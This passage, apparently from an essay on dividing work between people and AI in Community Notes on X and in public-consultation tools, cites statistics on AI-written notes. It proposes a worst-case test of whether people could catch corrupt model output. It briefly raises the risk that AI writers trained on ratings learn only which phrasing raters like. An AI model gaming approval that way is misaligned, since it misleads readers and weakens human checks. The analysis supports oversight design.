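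The largest example is Community Notes on X. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) describes a division of labour in which people and language models both write notes, but only people rate them. An algorithm then selects notes that raters with different views find helpful. R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026) found that 24 AI accounts wrote 31,464 notes between September 2025 and March 2026, or 7.4% of the total. X displayed 18.0% of the AI-written notes, more than double the rate for notes by people.

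The AI share of displayed notes then grew quickly. According to Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes*, eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of displayed notes in the first three weeks of May 2026.

AI notes don't always do better. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) tested one AI writer in the field and found that 13.07% of its notes earned helpful status, compared with 18.02% of people's notes. But raters were less likely to reject the AI's notes as unhelpful (1.12% against 4.13%). The AI submitted its notes later, so they collected fewer ratings, which makes a note less likely to earn helpful status. People's notes earned that status about twice as often in this test as in R Street's data, which suggests that the two studies covered different kinds of posts.

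Outsiders can check how notes are selected because X publishes the data and the algorithm. *Helpful Community Notes on X, by type of author* uses this data to track the share of helpful notes written by AI, though it warns that X releases the data late and sometimes inconsistently. Outsiders can't repeat an AI writer's choice of posts or wording. Readers can compare a displayed note with its sources, but that won't reveal a misleading post that no AI writer picked. If eight accounts write half the visible notes, a blind spot they share could affect much of the site. People can limit the damage by writing notes on the posts the AI accounts ignore, as long as enough of them keep doing so.

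Approval also becomes a weaker check if developers train the model to win it. The 2025 design feeds people's ratings back into the AI writers. This may make the writers more accurate, or it may only teach them which phrasing raters like, and no one can tell which has happened from the ratings alone.

X has since tried giving people more say over the writing. Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* reports that the AI drafts a note when a contributor asks for one, so a person chooses which post gets a note. Roboin's *X begins testing Collaborative Notes, in which AI writes Community Notes* (2026) reports that other contributors can suggest changes and see whether those changes were adopted and why.

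| System | What outsiders can repeat, given the data | What they can't repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Sensemaker with Gemini | The choice of common-ground statements, from the votes and stored topics | The topics, the summaries and the overview |
| Jigsaw's national project | The count of votes on each proposition | The drafting of the propositions |
| Community Notes | The choice of notes to display, from the ratings | The AI writers' choice of posts and wording |

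### When dividing the work is enough

An organiser can test a division of labour by assuming that the model's output is as bad as possible, then asking whether people would notice and could correct it before the result takes effect.

Generative social choice fails this test if it relies on predicted ratings alone. Someone who tampered with the predictions could get any statement onto the slate, and an outsider who repeated the procedure would confirm the wrong result. The published rule would still depend on an opaque step before it. The process passes if it includes the "trust, but verify" vote. Fish and colleagues point out that even if every output of the model were corrupt, the organiser could fall back on a slate chosen from people's votes, so the result would be no worse than without the model.

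Passing the test requires keeping residents' own comments eligible for selection, because a check of the model's output can miss what the model left out. Warren County could have let Gemini suggest topics, let commenters correct them, and used a published rule to pick five comments per topic based on the votes. It could have included Gemini's digest as a guide to these comments. A mistake in the digest would then have mattered less, because the volunteers would also have had 60 comments that no model had written or chosen.

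The county would have found Fish and colleagues' full check harder to carry out, because nobody can rate 3,940 ideas. It could instead let any group of residents nominate a comment as a challenger, and ask a random sample of people to rate the model's slate alongside the challengers. With five statements in the slate and 20 challengers, each person would give 25 ratings, far fewer than the 131 votes the average resident cast. The ratings would all have to come from people, because filling gaps with a model's predictions would make the check depend on the kind of computation it was meant to test.
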